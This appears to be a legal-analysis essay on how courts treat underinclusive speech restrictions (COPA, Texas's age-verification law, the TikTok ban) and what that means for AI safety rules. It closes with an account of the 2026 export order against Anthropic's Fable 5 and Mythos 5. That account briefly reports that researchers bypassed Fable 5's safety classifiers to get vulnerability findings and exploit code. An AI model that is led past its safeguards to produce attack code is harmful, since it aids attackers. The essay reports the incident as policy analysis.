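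This answer resembles Kaplan's, although Lasnik paid more attention to how hard the files were to find. It is also provisional, because he was deciding only what should happen while the case continued and did not ask whether a ban on posting the files would survive strict or intermediate scrutiny. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Washington, threw out an injunction in a related case, holding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing this kind of export-control decision. That casts doubt on whether Lasnik should have ruled at all, but the Ninth Circuit did not reject what he said about availability. By then, the Commerce Department had taken over control of most of these files. Export rules generally exclude published material, but the department adopted a special rule that requires a license to post ready-to-print gun files online.

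### What decided these cases

The different legal tests explain some of the results. Newspapers had the strongest protection because states wanted to punish them for publishing true facts. Corley faced a content-neutral law about what a program did, and Lasnik mostly applied administrative law. An AI developer challenging a rule about what its model may tell users would rely on *Daily Mail* and *Florida Star*, but would still have to show that the answers count as lawfully obtained, truthful information of public significance. The Justice Department's lawyers thought bomb instructions would meet the public significance requirement, which helps developers. A government defending a limit on the release of weights would prefer *Reimerdes*.

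But the judges also cared about how easily people could find the material. Radio listeners in Charleston had heard the boy's name without looking for it, and anyone who wanted DeCSS in late 1999 could get it. By contrast, the hydrogen bomb reports had been on the shelves of one library, and Lasnik suspected that the gun files took some skill to find. A popular open-weight model on a major hosting site looks like DeCSS in this respect. A stolen frontier model circulating among a few hackers looks more like the gun files, at least until someone posts it on a convenient website.

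The radio and the newspaper reported the same name, and the many copies of DeCSS were also the same. A rival's AI model is a different product from the developer's own, so the developer would have to show that the two could cause comparable harm, which Bunner did not need to do. *The Progressive* failed to make a similar showing in June 1979, when Warren compared Morland's article with the vaguer ones in the press and found them clearly different.

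In the New York case, it also mattered that Corley was spreading the program and urging others to do so. A company that released its own weights and then called any restriction futile would probably annoy a judge for the same reason. Kaplan's worry about rewarding bad behavior does not apply to a developer that kept its own weights private and points to a competitor's release. But Bunner won even though he had also passed on DeCSS, because the association no longer had a secret to protect.

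The government's interest in an AI safety rule would usually be to prevent attacks, not to keep information secret for its own sake. That interest remains even if thousands of people already have the information, because most of them will never use it but the next person to get it might. This makes a safety rule closer to the studios' case than to the association's. If the government instead said that its purpose was to keep a technique secret, wide circulation could defeat the rule, as it defeated the order against Bunner.

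## Foreign websites and search engines

American officials could make Defense Distributed take down its pistol files, but they could not make foreign websites that had copied the files do the same. Online pornography poses the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Congress and Texas each passed a law to keep it from children, but neither law covered everything a child could find. The federal law did not apply to foreign websites, probably because Congress had no practical way to control them. Texas deliberately exempted search engines, and its definition of a pornographic website left out most social media.

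### Filters and the foreign 40 percent

Congress passed the Child Online Protection Act (COPA) in 1998, a year after the Supreme Court struck down Congress's first attempt to protect children from sexual material on the internet. COPA made it a crime to knowingly post material "harmful to minors" on the Web for commercial purposes, with penalties of up to $50,000 and six months in prison. Operators could defend themselves by showing that they had asked visitors for a credit card or other proof of age. The American Civil Liberties Union and other plaintiffs sued the day after COPA became law, and a federal judge in Pennsylvania blocked it before the government prosecuted anyone.

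In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court kept that order in place by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion applied strict scrutiny, which required COPA to be the least restrictive effective way to protect children. The plaintiffs proposed filtering software, which parents can install on a child's computer without affecting what other adults read. The government had to show that filters would work less well than COPA, and it had not done so.

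Foreign websites weakened the government's case for COPA over filters. One witness had estimated that 40 percent of the harmful material came from abroad. COPA did nothing about that material, whereas a filter can block a page wherever it comes from. Kennedy wrote that for this reason alone, filters might be more effective. He expected COPA to become even less effective if the Court upheld it, because American pornographers could move their operations overseas.

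He had other reasons to prefer filters. Some minors have their own credit cards, and filters can screen email as well as websites. A commission that COPA created to study the options also scored filters at 6.5 or 7.4 for effectiveness, depending on the type, compared with 5.9 for adult identification services and 5.5 for credit card checks.

Kennedy wrote that the question was whether COPA would reach more of the material than less restrictive alternatives would, so the government could not defend the law just by pointing out that it covered the 60 percent on American websites. COPA's failure to reach the 40 percent on foreign websites counted against it mainly because filters could block that material. If filters had also worked only on American websites, the 40 percent figure would not have been a reason to prefer them.

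Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by two others, thought Kennedy was making the wrong comparison. Families could already buy filters, but children were still seeing pornography, so Breyer asked whether COPA would "significantly advance the ball" compared with a world that already had filters. Even if every foreign operator ignored COPA, which he considered unrealistic, the law would still affect 60 percent of commercial pornography online, and he did not think that was insignificant. Kennedy answered that this approach could justify any restriction on speech, since the government would only have to show that the restriction added something.

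Breyer's 60 percent is a share of the pornography, though, not of the children who would avoid it. An age check would protect a child who opened an American website by accident, but a determined teenager could switch to a foreign one. Neither opinion includes an estimate of how many children would switch.

An AI developer who cites *Ashcroft* therefore has to name a less restrictive measure that would also work against people who use foreign chatbots, not just show that a foreign chatbot gives the same dangerous answer. Screening orders for synthetic DNA might be such a measure, because a supplier can refuse a suspicious order whichever model the customer consulted.

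### A gap the Third Circuit declined to judge

The Supreme Court sent COPA back for a trial, partly because the factual record about the internet was five years old. In 2007 the trial judge found that about half of sexually explicit websites were foreign and that filters generally blocked about 95 percent of sexually explicit material. The judge ruled COPA unconstitutional for several reasons, including that it was underinclusive because it did not cover foreign websites.

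The government argued on appeal that COPA did apply to foreign websites. In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Mukasey*, Judge Greenberg (2008) replied for the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, that the Supreme Court had already concluded otherwise. But he was less sure than the trial judge that the gap made COPA underinclusive in the constitutional sense, and he set out arguments on each side.

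In the government's favor, he saw no evidence that Congress wanted to favor foreign publishers or to control which subjects people could discuss. Congress would probably have liked to restrict foreign websites too. The trial judge had explained that this was impractical because American courts may lack jurisdiction over a foreign operator and, even when they have it, may be unable to enforce their orders.

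On the other hand, a law that missed half of its supposed targets might make a court doubt that Congress was trying to protect children. Greenberg pointed out that Congress could still promote filters, which work wherever a site is based. He thought that failing to address foreign pornography might suggest an "ulterior, impermissible motive", but he left the question undecided because COPA was unconstitutional on other grounds.

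The court counted foreign websites against COPA in two other parts of the opinion. They were one reason it found filters more effective, as they had been for Kennedy. They also made COPA's burden on American websites heavier, because visitors who did not want to identify themselves could go to a foreign website instead, and the American websites would lose visitors they were entitled to have. An AI developer could make a similar argument if customers with legitimate questions about biology left for a foreign competitor whose model refused less often.

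At oral argument, the government compared filters to a belt and COPA to suspenders, and said Congress could use both. The court answered that if the belt works at least as well, the government can't prosecute people for not wearing suspenders. According to the Media Coalition's case summary, *ACLU v. Mukasey*, the Supreme Court declined to hear another appeal in 2009. The government never enforced COPA.

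The court's answer compares each measure alone, which could be a serious mistake if the danger is a pandemic. Suppose 100 people would succeed in making a dangerous pathogen if nobody stopped them. DNA screening alone would stop 90, and a rule on chatbots alone would stop 50. If the chatbot rule would also stop half of the 10 people who get past screening, using both would leave five successes instead of 10. The comparison in *Mukasey* leaves out the five additional successes prevented, which are relevant to Breyer's question. A government could argue that screening is not "at least as effective" unless it does as well alone as the two measures do together. *Mukasey* offers little support for that argument, so the government would probably have to rely on how much worse a pandemic is than the harm in that case.

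### One-third of a website

In 2023 Texas passed H.B. 1181, which requires a commercial website to check that visitors are adults if more than one-third of its material is sexual material harmful to minors. Visitors can prove their age with government identification or transaction records, such as those for a job or a mortgage. A website that knowingly fails to check faces penalties of up to $10,000 a day, plus up to $250,000 if minors gain access as a result. By the time the law reached the Supreme Court, at least 21 other states had similar laws.

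The law expressly exempts search engines. It does not mention social media websites, but they fall outside it if sexual material makes up no more than a third of their content.

A trade association for the pornography industry, several website operators and a performer sued. Judge David Ezra blocked the law the day before it was due to take effect. He applied strict scrutiny and, according to Kiowa County Press' *Court blocks law imposing restrictions on adult websites*, called the law "severely underinclusive." He was mainly concerned that it missed the pornography that children can find most easily. A search engine could show explicit images without checking anyone's age, and a large social media website could host entire forums of pornography as long as they made up less than a third of the site. Like Kennedy in *Ashcroft*, he also thought that encouraging parents to use filters would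 restrict less speech.

The Fifth Circuit (2024) lifted the order against the age checks because it thought they needed only a rational basis. The plaintiffs appealed. The Free Speech Coalition's *Reply Brief for Petitioners* (2024) presented underinclusiveness as one of three reasons the law would probably fail strict scrutiny. It also argued that the law's unequal treatment of speakers was enough by itself to require strict scrutiny.

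The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Texas in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), but applied intermediate scrutiny. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that minors have no right to see material that is obscene for them, and that states may require proof of age to enforce this limit. He considered the burden on adults incidental because they have a right to see the material but no right to avoid proving their age.

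He distinguished *Ashcroft* by describing COPA as a ban. Under COPA, prosecutors could charge a website operator who had checked every visitor's age, and the operator would have to prove this as a defense. Under the Texas law, the state has to prove that the operator failed to check. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that both laws burdened adults' access to protected speech because of its content, so both should face strict scrutiny. She thought the Texas law might survive strict scrutiny if the state had no equally effective way to protect children that burdened adults less.

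The choice of test made the comparison with filters irrelevant. Thomas wrote that even if filters worked as well or better, Texas did not have to use the least restrictive means. It was enough that the state would protect children less effectively without the law. This standard is close to the one Breyer had used in his *Ashcroft* dissent.

The gaps also mattered much less under this test. The Supreme Court repeated that a state need not deal with a whole problem at once, and it gave a reason for each omission. Social media websites had no special exemption and fell outside the law only when they contained a lower proportion of sexual material. Texas could reasonably conclude that websites with a higher proportion are less suitable for children. The law exempted search engines, but they have less control over the websites they link to.

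Both reasons explain where Texas drew its lines, but not how much pornography children can still find. A website with a million videos, 300,000 of them explicit, falls outside the law, while one with 1,000 videos, 400 of them explicit, has to check ages, even though a child can find far more pornography on the first. The one-third threshold is a reasonable way to identify websites that are mainly for adults, but a poor measure of how much pornography a website offers. Under strict scrutiny, as in *Brown*, Texas would probably have needed evidence that the websites it left out did less harm.

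An AI developer would first respond that *Paxton* concerns speech the Constitution does not protect for children. Thomas wrote that a lesser burden on fully protected speech receives the same scrutiny as a ban. So if a chatbot's answers about viruses are fully protected, a legislature can't get intermediate scrutiny just by requiring an identity check instead of banning the answers. *Paxton* is more useful to a government defending a content-neutral rule, such as one on securing model weights, because intermediate scrutiny would apply anyway.

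The opinion also suggests how hard it would be for the government to satisfy strict scrutiny. Thomas wrote that the Court had only once held that a law both triggered and satisfied strict scrutiny under the First Amendment, in *Holder*, the case about teaching terrorist groups. He did not count *Williams-Yulee*, because only four of the five justices in that majority thought strict scrutiny applied. He called *Holder* unusual because of its deference to the executive branch.

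### Inability and choice

The arguments in *Mukasey* depend on a distinction between sources that lawmakers cannot reach and sources they choose not to regulate. If Congress restricts American websites because it has no power over a publisher in Prague, the gap is weak evidence of a hidden motive. If it could regulate a website in Chicago but exempts it, a court has more reason to ask why. No court has made this distinction a formal rule, but it fits the pretext inference from *Williams-Yulee*. The distinction matters much less for efficacy, because a child sees the same pictures on a foreign website whether Congress overlooked it or tried hard to block it.

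A deliberate exemption may also have a good explanation, as the one for search engines did in *Paxton*. Indiana's similar law excluded newspapers and news services too. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana (2024) noted that these could publish unlimited amounts of the material without checking anyone's age. Indiana may have wanted to protect the press, but a lack of control over content can't explain the exclusion, since newspapers choose what they print.

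Some gaps in a law's coverage result partly from inability and partly from choice. Congress could not easily punish foreign publishers under COPA, but it could protect children from foreign pornography by promoting filters. Some foreign companies are also within a state's reach. Website operators based in the Czech Republic joined the suit against Texas, evidently because they expected the state to enforce H.B. 1181 against them. Texas argued that foreign companies had no First Amendment claims, but Judge Ezra answered that the foreign plaintiffs wanted to distribute material in the United States, where the First Amendment protected them (Techdirt, 2023).

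### What American law could reach

The law can also reach some rival sources of AI help. The division below is a practical estimate of which ones, since no court has considered the question for AI.

| Source | Mostly within reach | Mostly out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign developer's hosted chatbot | Its sales and other business in the United States | A company with no American business that ignores American judgments |
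| Foreign open-weight model | American websites that host the files, and American companies that sell access to the model | Foreign download sites and copies on private computers |
| American open-weight model | Future releases | Copies people have already downloaded |
| Search engine | Companies that operate in the United States | Foreign search engines with no American business |

A statute could apply to any company that offers a sufficiently capable chatbot to Americans, wherever the company is based. If a foreign developer then ignored the statute, the gap would be a failure of enforcement and poor evidence that the legislature's stated purpose was a pretext. If the statute covered only American developers, the government would have to explain why it exempted foreign companies that it could have regulated. It might say that it lacked the power to inspect them. That explanation would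 be more convincing if the statute required companies to allow inspections than if it simply banned certain answers.

Kennedy's worry that publishers would move overseas applies less to frontier developers, who would have to move or replace large data centers and many specialized staff. But the efficacy argument depends on their users, who can switch to a foreign chatbot in minutes.

The government can do little about private copies of a foreign model's weights once Americans have downloaded them. It could order American hosting websites to remove the files, but this would raise a First Amendment problem. *Lamont* protected an American's right to receive a magazine from China, and if weights are speech, a user could claim a similar right to receive a model. That would be a respectable reason for a legislature to leave downloads alone. The legislature would have more trouble explaining why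 it let an American company sell convenient access to the same model while forbidding a frontier developer to give the same answers.

The wording of the statute could matter a lot for open-weight models released by American companies. If the statute covers every model above a certain level of capability, and most open-weight models fall below that level, those models are in the same position as social media websites in Texas, which fall outside the law because of a general threshold rather than a special exemption. A capability threshold is arguably better than the Texas one, since it measures something closely related to the harm. A statute that exempted open-weight models by name, however capable they were, would need a separate justification.

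The justification that worked for search engines would not work well here, because a developer has complete control over whether to release its weights, even though it has little control over them afterward. The legislature might instead say that open models help researchers and small companies. That could dispel the suspicion that it wanted to punish the regulated developers, but the legislature would be conceding, as Ladue did by exempting some signs, that some goals matter more than the stated danger. And if the exempt models gave equally dangerous help, the rule would still do little good.

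Exempting search engines would be the clearest case of a choice by Congress, because the best-known ones are American companies that it could regulate. The reason accepted in *Paxton* applies fairly well here, because a search engine links to pages that other people wrote, while a chatbot composes an answer. But many search engines now also display answers written by AI. An exemption that covered those answers could let a company provide through its search page the help that the law forbids its chatbot to give, and a lack of control over the content would no longer explain the exemption.

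That difference in control might justify exempting ordinary search results under intermediate scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny, the government would also need evidence that a chatbot gives people dangerous help they could not get by searching. Researchers have tried to measure this added help for biological weapons.

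## TikTok v. Garland: a law aimed at one company

TikTok is a video app whose parent company, ByteDance, operates in China. Although Congress could do little about pornographers abroad, it could restrict TikTok because American companies distributed and hosted the app. In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act with broad support from both parties. The Act made it illegal to distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States from January 19, 2025, unless ByteDance first sold it in a way that ended China's control.

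The Act covers apps in two ways. It names ByteDance and TikTok, and it lets the president designate other apps if a "foreign adversary" (China or one of three other countries) controls the company and the president finds a significant threat to national security. The president can designate an app only if its company has more than a million monthly users and lets them share content, and apps meant mainly for reviews of products, businesses or travel are exempt. A Chinese app that only sold things would fall outside the Act, however much data it collected on its customers.

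The government gave two reasons for the Act. China could use TikTok to collect data on 170 million American users, and it could secretly change which videos they saw. TikTok replied that the concern about data was a pretext, because other companies with operations in China also collected Americans' data. It also questioned the law's efficacy, arguing that China was unlikely to demand TikTok's data because it had "more effective and efficient means" of getting information.

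### When singling out speakers raises the level of scrutiny

The courts first had to decide how much suspicion a law deserves just because it targets one speaker. A leading precedent is the Supreme Court's *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983). Minnesota had exempted newspapers from its sales tax, but in 1971 it began to tax the ink and paper they used. Three years later it exempted the first $100,000 of ink and paper each publication used in a year, which left only 11 publishers paying. They produced 14 of the state's 388 paid-circulation newspapers, and one publisher, the Minneapolis Star & Tribune Company, paid about two-thirds of the total tax.

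The Court struck down the tax even though Justice Sandra Day O'Connor found no sign, apart from the tax's structure, that legislators wanted to censor anyone. She explained that a government is unlikely to ruin a few taxpayers with a tax that all its other constituents must pay too. When it taxes only the press, that political protection weakens, and the threat of a higher tax can deter newspapers from criticizing officials. Minnesota therefore had to justify treating the press differently by some special characteristic of the press, or by a compelling interest that it could not achieve any other way. Raising revenue was not enough, since the state could tax businesses generally. The Court separately objected that so few newspapers paid the tax, because officials could easily abuse a power to single out particular members of the press.

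O'Connor described an earlier tax that shows how such abuse might work. In the 1930s Louisiana taxed advertising in newspapers with a weekly circulation above 20,000, which affected 13 of at least 124 publishers. All but one of the taxed papers had opposed Senator Huey Long, and Long and the governor sent legislators a circular calling it "a tax on lying". The Court struck down the tax in 1936. A threshold of computing power or revenue could also look neutral but catch only companies that had annoyed the government, so a court would probably check which companies exceed it.

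The Supreme Court was more tolerant in *Turner*, the 1994 case about requiring cable companies to carry local stations. It applied more than minimal review because the law put special obligations on cable operators, but not strict scrutiny. A cable operator controlled the line into a subscriber's home and could use it to shut out local stations. This special characteristic explained why Congress had regulated cable and not other media. The law also covered almost every cable system in the country. In *Leathers v. Medlock* (1991), the Court had similarly let Arkansas tax cable television differently from other media, because the state's general sales tax covered a broad range of goods and services and did not single out the press.

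Frontier AI rules fall between these cases. The models' capability is a special characteristic related to the danger, as the cable operators' control of the line was. But a frontier rule might cover about as few companies as Minnesota's tax did, and officials could threaten to tighten it without upsetting many voters.

### The D.C. Circuit applies strict scrutiny

In December 2024, a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, unanimously upheld the Act. Judge Douglas Ginsburg's majority opinion rejected the argument that singling out TikTok was enough to require strict scrutiny. The court had rejected a similar argument in 1998 about a statute that named particular telephone companies. But the government's concern about manipulated videos was about their content, so Ginsburg assumed that strict scrutiny applied and found that the Act survived it.

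One of his reasons for treating TikTok as special was circular. He noted that TikTok was the only global platform of its kind that Congress and the president had designated as foreign-controlled, but Congress can't justify singling out a company by pointing out that it has done so. His better reason was that the government's evidence about data and manipulation concerned TikTok specifically.

Ginsburg responded to the objection that other companies collected similar data by writing that the Act's failure to solve the whole problem "does not mean it was not a step in the right direction." Congress had also passed a companion law limiting what data brokers could pass to adversary countries, and the president could later use the Act's general route against other apps. TikTok had not named any company with a comparable American platform and equivalent ties to China. Citing *Williams-Yulee*, Ginsburg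 added that even if it had, Congress could start with its most pressing concern, and years of negotiations showed that this was TikTok.

Ginsburg explained that courts ask about underinclusiveness mainly to check that the government's stated interest is real. A gap invalidates the law only if the law gives that interest "ineffective or remote support" or "limited incremental support". This test allows an argument about efficacy, but that argument fit TikTok's case poorly because a sale would end China's access to TikTok's data regardless of what other apps collected. An AI rule that only sent attackers to an equally capable model would be a better example of limited incremental support.

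TikTok also claimed that the Act denied it equal treatment. It cited a 1988 case in which the D.C. Circuit ruled against a law aimed at a single publisher, Rupert Murdoch. Congress had changed the rules on owning both a newspaper and a television station, and the change hurt only Murdoch, whose only apparent difference from similar owners was "an accident of timing". Ginsburg thought TikTok's history and its ties to China were a real difference. A statute that restricted whichever AI company first released a powerful model would look more like the Murdoch law if rivals released equally powerful models a month later.

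Following *Holder*, the case about teaching terrorist groups, Ginsburg gave great weight to the government's predictions about national security. The government admitted that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate videos in the United States. But it knew that ByteDance had censored content elsewhere at China's demand, and it predicted that TikTok would try to comply with a similar demand about American users. Ginsburg accepted this prediction as an "informed judgment".

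Ginsburg was equally deferential to the government about safeguards. TikTok had proposed an agreement under which Oracle, an American technology company, would inspect its source code, and the government could shut the app down in some circumstances. Officials doubted that Oracle's review would be adequate and did not trust ByteDance to keep its promises. Ginsburg treated this as a disagreement about judgment, not facts, so he saw no need for further proceedings. An AI developer could lose an argument about its own safeguards in the same way if officials accepted all of its test results but still found the remaining risk too high.

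In *DC Circuit Says the TikTok Ban Is Censorship, But Upholds It Anyway*, law professor Eric Goldman called the ruling "troubling" and an example of how flexible judges' attitudes toward censorship are. In *What's Next After Court Upholds TikTok Ban*, Lyons (2024) found the result unsurprising because TikTok had done poorly at oral argument.

The deference seems hard to square with *Brown*, which made the government bear the risk of uncertainty. Whether Oracle could detect hidden code is at least partly a factual question, and calling it a matter of judgment spares the government from proving its answer. But Ginsburg limited the ruling, calling it "fact-bound" and saying the government deserved extra deference because Congress and successive presidents had repeatedly acted on the same concern.

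Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan agreed with the result but would have applied only intermediate scrutiny, partly because Congress has restricted foreign control of mass communications since it began licensing radio operators in 1912.

### The Supreme Court applies intermediate scrutiny

The Supreme Court heard the case on January 10, 2025, and unanimously upheld the Act a week later. The unsigned opinion assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and relied only on the government's interest in protecting data. That interest was unrelated to the content of TikTok's videos, and TikTok could not avoid the Act by changing them.

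The justices acknowledged that laws aimed at particular speakers are often a way to control content. But they thought TikTok's scale, its "susceptibility to foreign adversary control" and the amount of sensitive data it collects justified treating it differently. That data can include the names, photos and notes in a user's contact list. The justices also emphasized that their holding was narrow, writing that a law targeting any other speaker would require "a distinct inquiry and separate considerations."

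TikTok argued that the Act was underinclusive because it exempted apps that were "as capable as TikTok of collecting Americans' data." The Court answered in a few sentences, repeating from *Williams-Yulee* that a government need not address a whole problem at once and adding that Congress had good reason to single out TikTok. In *Brown*, by contrast, California had lacked a persuasive reason for singling out video game sellers. So the features that kept the Court from applying strict scrutiny also defeated the underinclusiveness claim.

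The Court also rejected TikTok's argument that its data was less useful to China because China had other sources. China had spent years assembling data on Americans, and the justices treated that as a reason to take the threat from TikTok seriously. They deferred to Congress's prediction that China might use TikTok, because legislators often have to act before complete evidence exists and because information about national security threats can be hard to obtain. The Court's view makes sense for data, since each new dataset can add to what China already knows, but it makes less sense for instructions, which a person needs only once.

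The government's other reason for the Act, its concern about manipulated videos, could have made the law harder to defend. *House Report 118-417*, a U.S. House committee report on the bill, mentioned misinformation and propaganda as well as data collection. The Court did not decide whether the concern about manipulated videos was content based. It found that Congress would have passed the Act for data protection alone, partly because the committee had focused overwhelmingly on data.

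Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought the Court should have held, rather than assumed, that the First Amendment applied, because TikTok expresses itself by choosing and arranging videos. Justice Neil Gorsuch seriously doubted that the Act was content neutral. He was glad the Court had not endorsed the government's worry about secret manipulation, writing, "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" He still voted to uphold the Act because he found the government's interest in protecting Americans' data compelling and thought officials had spent years looking for milder solutions without success.

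Gorsuch also came closest to addressing the problem of substitutes. He did not know whether the Act would work, because a determined adversary "may just seek to replace one lost surveillance application with another." But he considered that a question of the law's wisdom, not its constitutionality. A government could cite this passage to defend an AI rule, although no other justice joined it and Gorsuch called his observations tentative.

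### A law aimed at frontier developers

The government could defend a statute that targeted a few frontier developers by citing the capability of their models, much as Congress relied on the data TikTok collected. It could also cite the number of people who use those models. But it could not cite foreign control if the developers were American. In *TikTok*, foreign control explained why Congress had left alone American apps that collected similar data, and it gave the courts more reason to defer.

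The government might partly fill this gap if a foreign adversary could steal a frontier model's weights. A rule requiring developers to guard their weights would then address a foreign threat without depending on what the model tells users, and *TikTok* would be a useful precedent for it.

The case is much less useful for defending limits on a model's outputs. TikTok could not avoid the Act by changing its speech, but a developer could comply with a ban on explaining how to grow a virus by changing its model's answers. That suggests the ban is content based. The Supreme Court also contrasted the Act with the law in *Holder*, which regulated speech according to its function or purpose, and a ban on teaching people to make weapons would probably regulate speech in the same way.

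The government would have to rely on *Holder* and the D.C. Circuit's opinion to defend such a ban under strict scrutiny. But the Supreme Court affirmed the D.C. Circuit's judgment for different reasons and did not decide whether the Act would have survived strict scrutiny.

Some rules would have mixed purposes. Officials might defend a limit on releasing weights as a way to keep the weights from foreign militaries and dangerous answers from the public. If a court found that only the second purpose was content based, it might ask, as the justices did in *TikTok*, whether the legislature would have adopted the limit without that purpose.

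A law that names particular AI companies would probably be riskier than one that sets a general threshold. TikTok could not identify a comparable platform with equivalent ties to China, but a named AI company might easily identify a rival with an equally capable model. The government could still say it was starting with its most pressing concern, but it would then need evidence that the named company posed a more pressing concern than its rival.

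Deference may also help the government less on efficacy. The main dispute about data in *TikTok* was over what China would do, and neither the company nor the judges had much information about that. An AI case would turn partly on how much an attacker could do with the next best model. If that model is open-weight, researchers can download and test it, so a court has less reason to accept the government's judgment in place of test results. The government would have a better claim to deference on whether attackers would switch models, since intelligence agencies may know things about attackers that nobody else does.

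The *TikTok* courts also had a long record to defer to. A government committee began questioning ByteDance in 2019, and officials negotiated with the company through 2021 and 2022 before concluding its proposals were inadequate. If officials restricted an AI model within days of learning what it could do, they would have a much smaller record to show a judge.

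## The 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models

On June 12, 2026, officials demanded that Anthropic, the American AI company that makes the Claude models, withdraw its two newest models, and that evening the Commerce Department restricted them under export-control law. Anthropic had only a few hours to talk with officials, whereas ByteDance had years before Congress passed the law against TikTok. Anthropic replied that other companies' models could do the same things. The dispute is probably the closest any real case has come to testing the underinclusiveness argument against a frontier safety rule, but the government lifted the order before any court ruled on it.

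### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for cyber defense. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations and block requests that appear to seek help with hacking. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

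Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

The two sides describe June 12 differently. A source at Anthropic said that officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that they did not explain (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*).

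At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", which included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He mentioned a risk that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models, but Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

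Anthropic responded the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had reviewed a demonstration of the bypass and called the results "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" that other public models could find without any bypass. It argued that applying this standard to the whole industry would prevent anyone from releasing a new frontier model.

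On June 26, Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again but kept the controls on Fable 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The less guarded model came back first, but its users were organizations the government had vetted. Lutnick withdrew the rest of the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time.

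One lawsuit challenged the order. Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, relied on Fable 5 and had Canadian programmers working from Canada. It sued in Washington on June 23, and Anthropic did not join, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The government withdrew the order a week later, and there is no known ruling. A judge might now dismiss the case as moot because there is no order left to cancel.

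### A private letter and a hosted model

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. Most of its controls are public rules, but the bureau can also send an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. The bureau has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before it wrote a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

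The tool practically guarantees an underinclusiveness argument, because it lets the government regulate one company and leave its competitors alone.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal authorities Lutnick cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. That regulation is an awkward basis for an order that also covered Canadians and Britons.

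It was also unclear whether Anthropic had exported anything. When someone in Toronto uses Fable 5, the model runs on computers that Anthropic controls, and the user receives only the answer. The export rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who never sees the model's weights or source code has not received the technology. The bureau took a similar view of cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

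Commerce might reply that access can leak the technology. A foreign lab can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that this reply would probably fail, because the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

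Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests a different theory. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers might fit that definition, for example if they helped someone build tools for a cyberattack. This theory avoids the problem of remote access because the user plainly receives the answer. But it would weaken the government's defense against a First Amendment challenge, because the control would depend on what the answer says.

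Section 734.7 of the regulations excludes software that has been published or widely disseminated. The Harvard Law Review essay considers this exclusion a plausible defense for Anthropic. That seems optimistic, because people could use Fable 5 but could not download it. The exclusion fits an open-weight model much better. Export law may therefore be able to restrict a developer that keeps its weights private but not one that releases them publicly.

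The government would have a reasonable explanation for that gap, because the exclusion protects free access to information. But attackers could still use the open-weight model.

### What rival models could do

Anthropic's strongest evidence comes from its own testing. The company found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified for Amazon's researchers. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit that had been demonstrated.

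Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outside experts agreed with it. On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and researchers, led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, asked the government to lift the order. Their letter called models like Mythos "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. The letter named GPT-5.5 and Kimi among the alternatives. The signers were giving their professional opinion, not reporting a controlled comparison.

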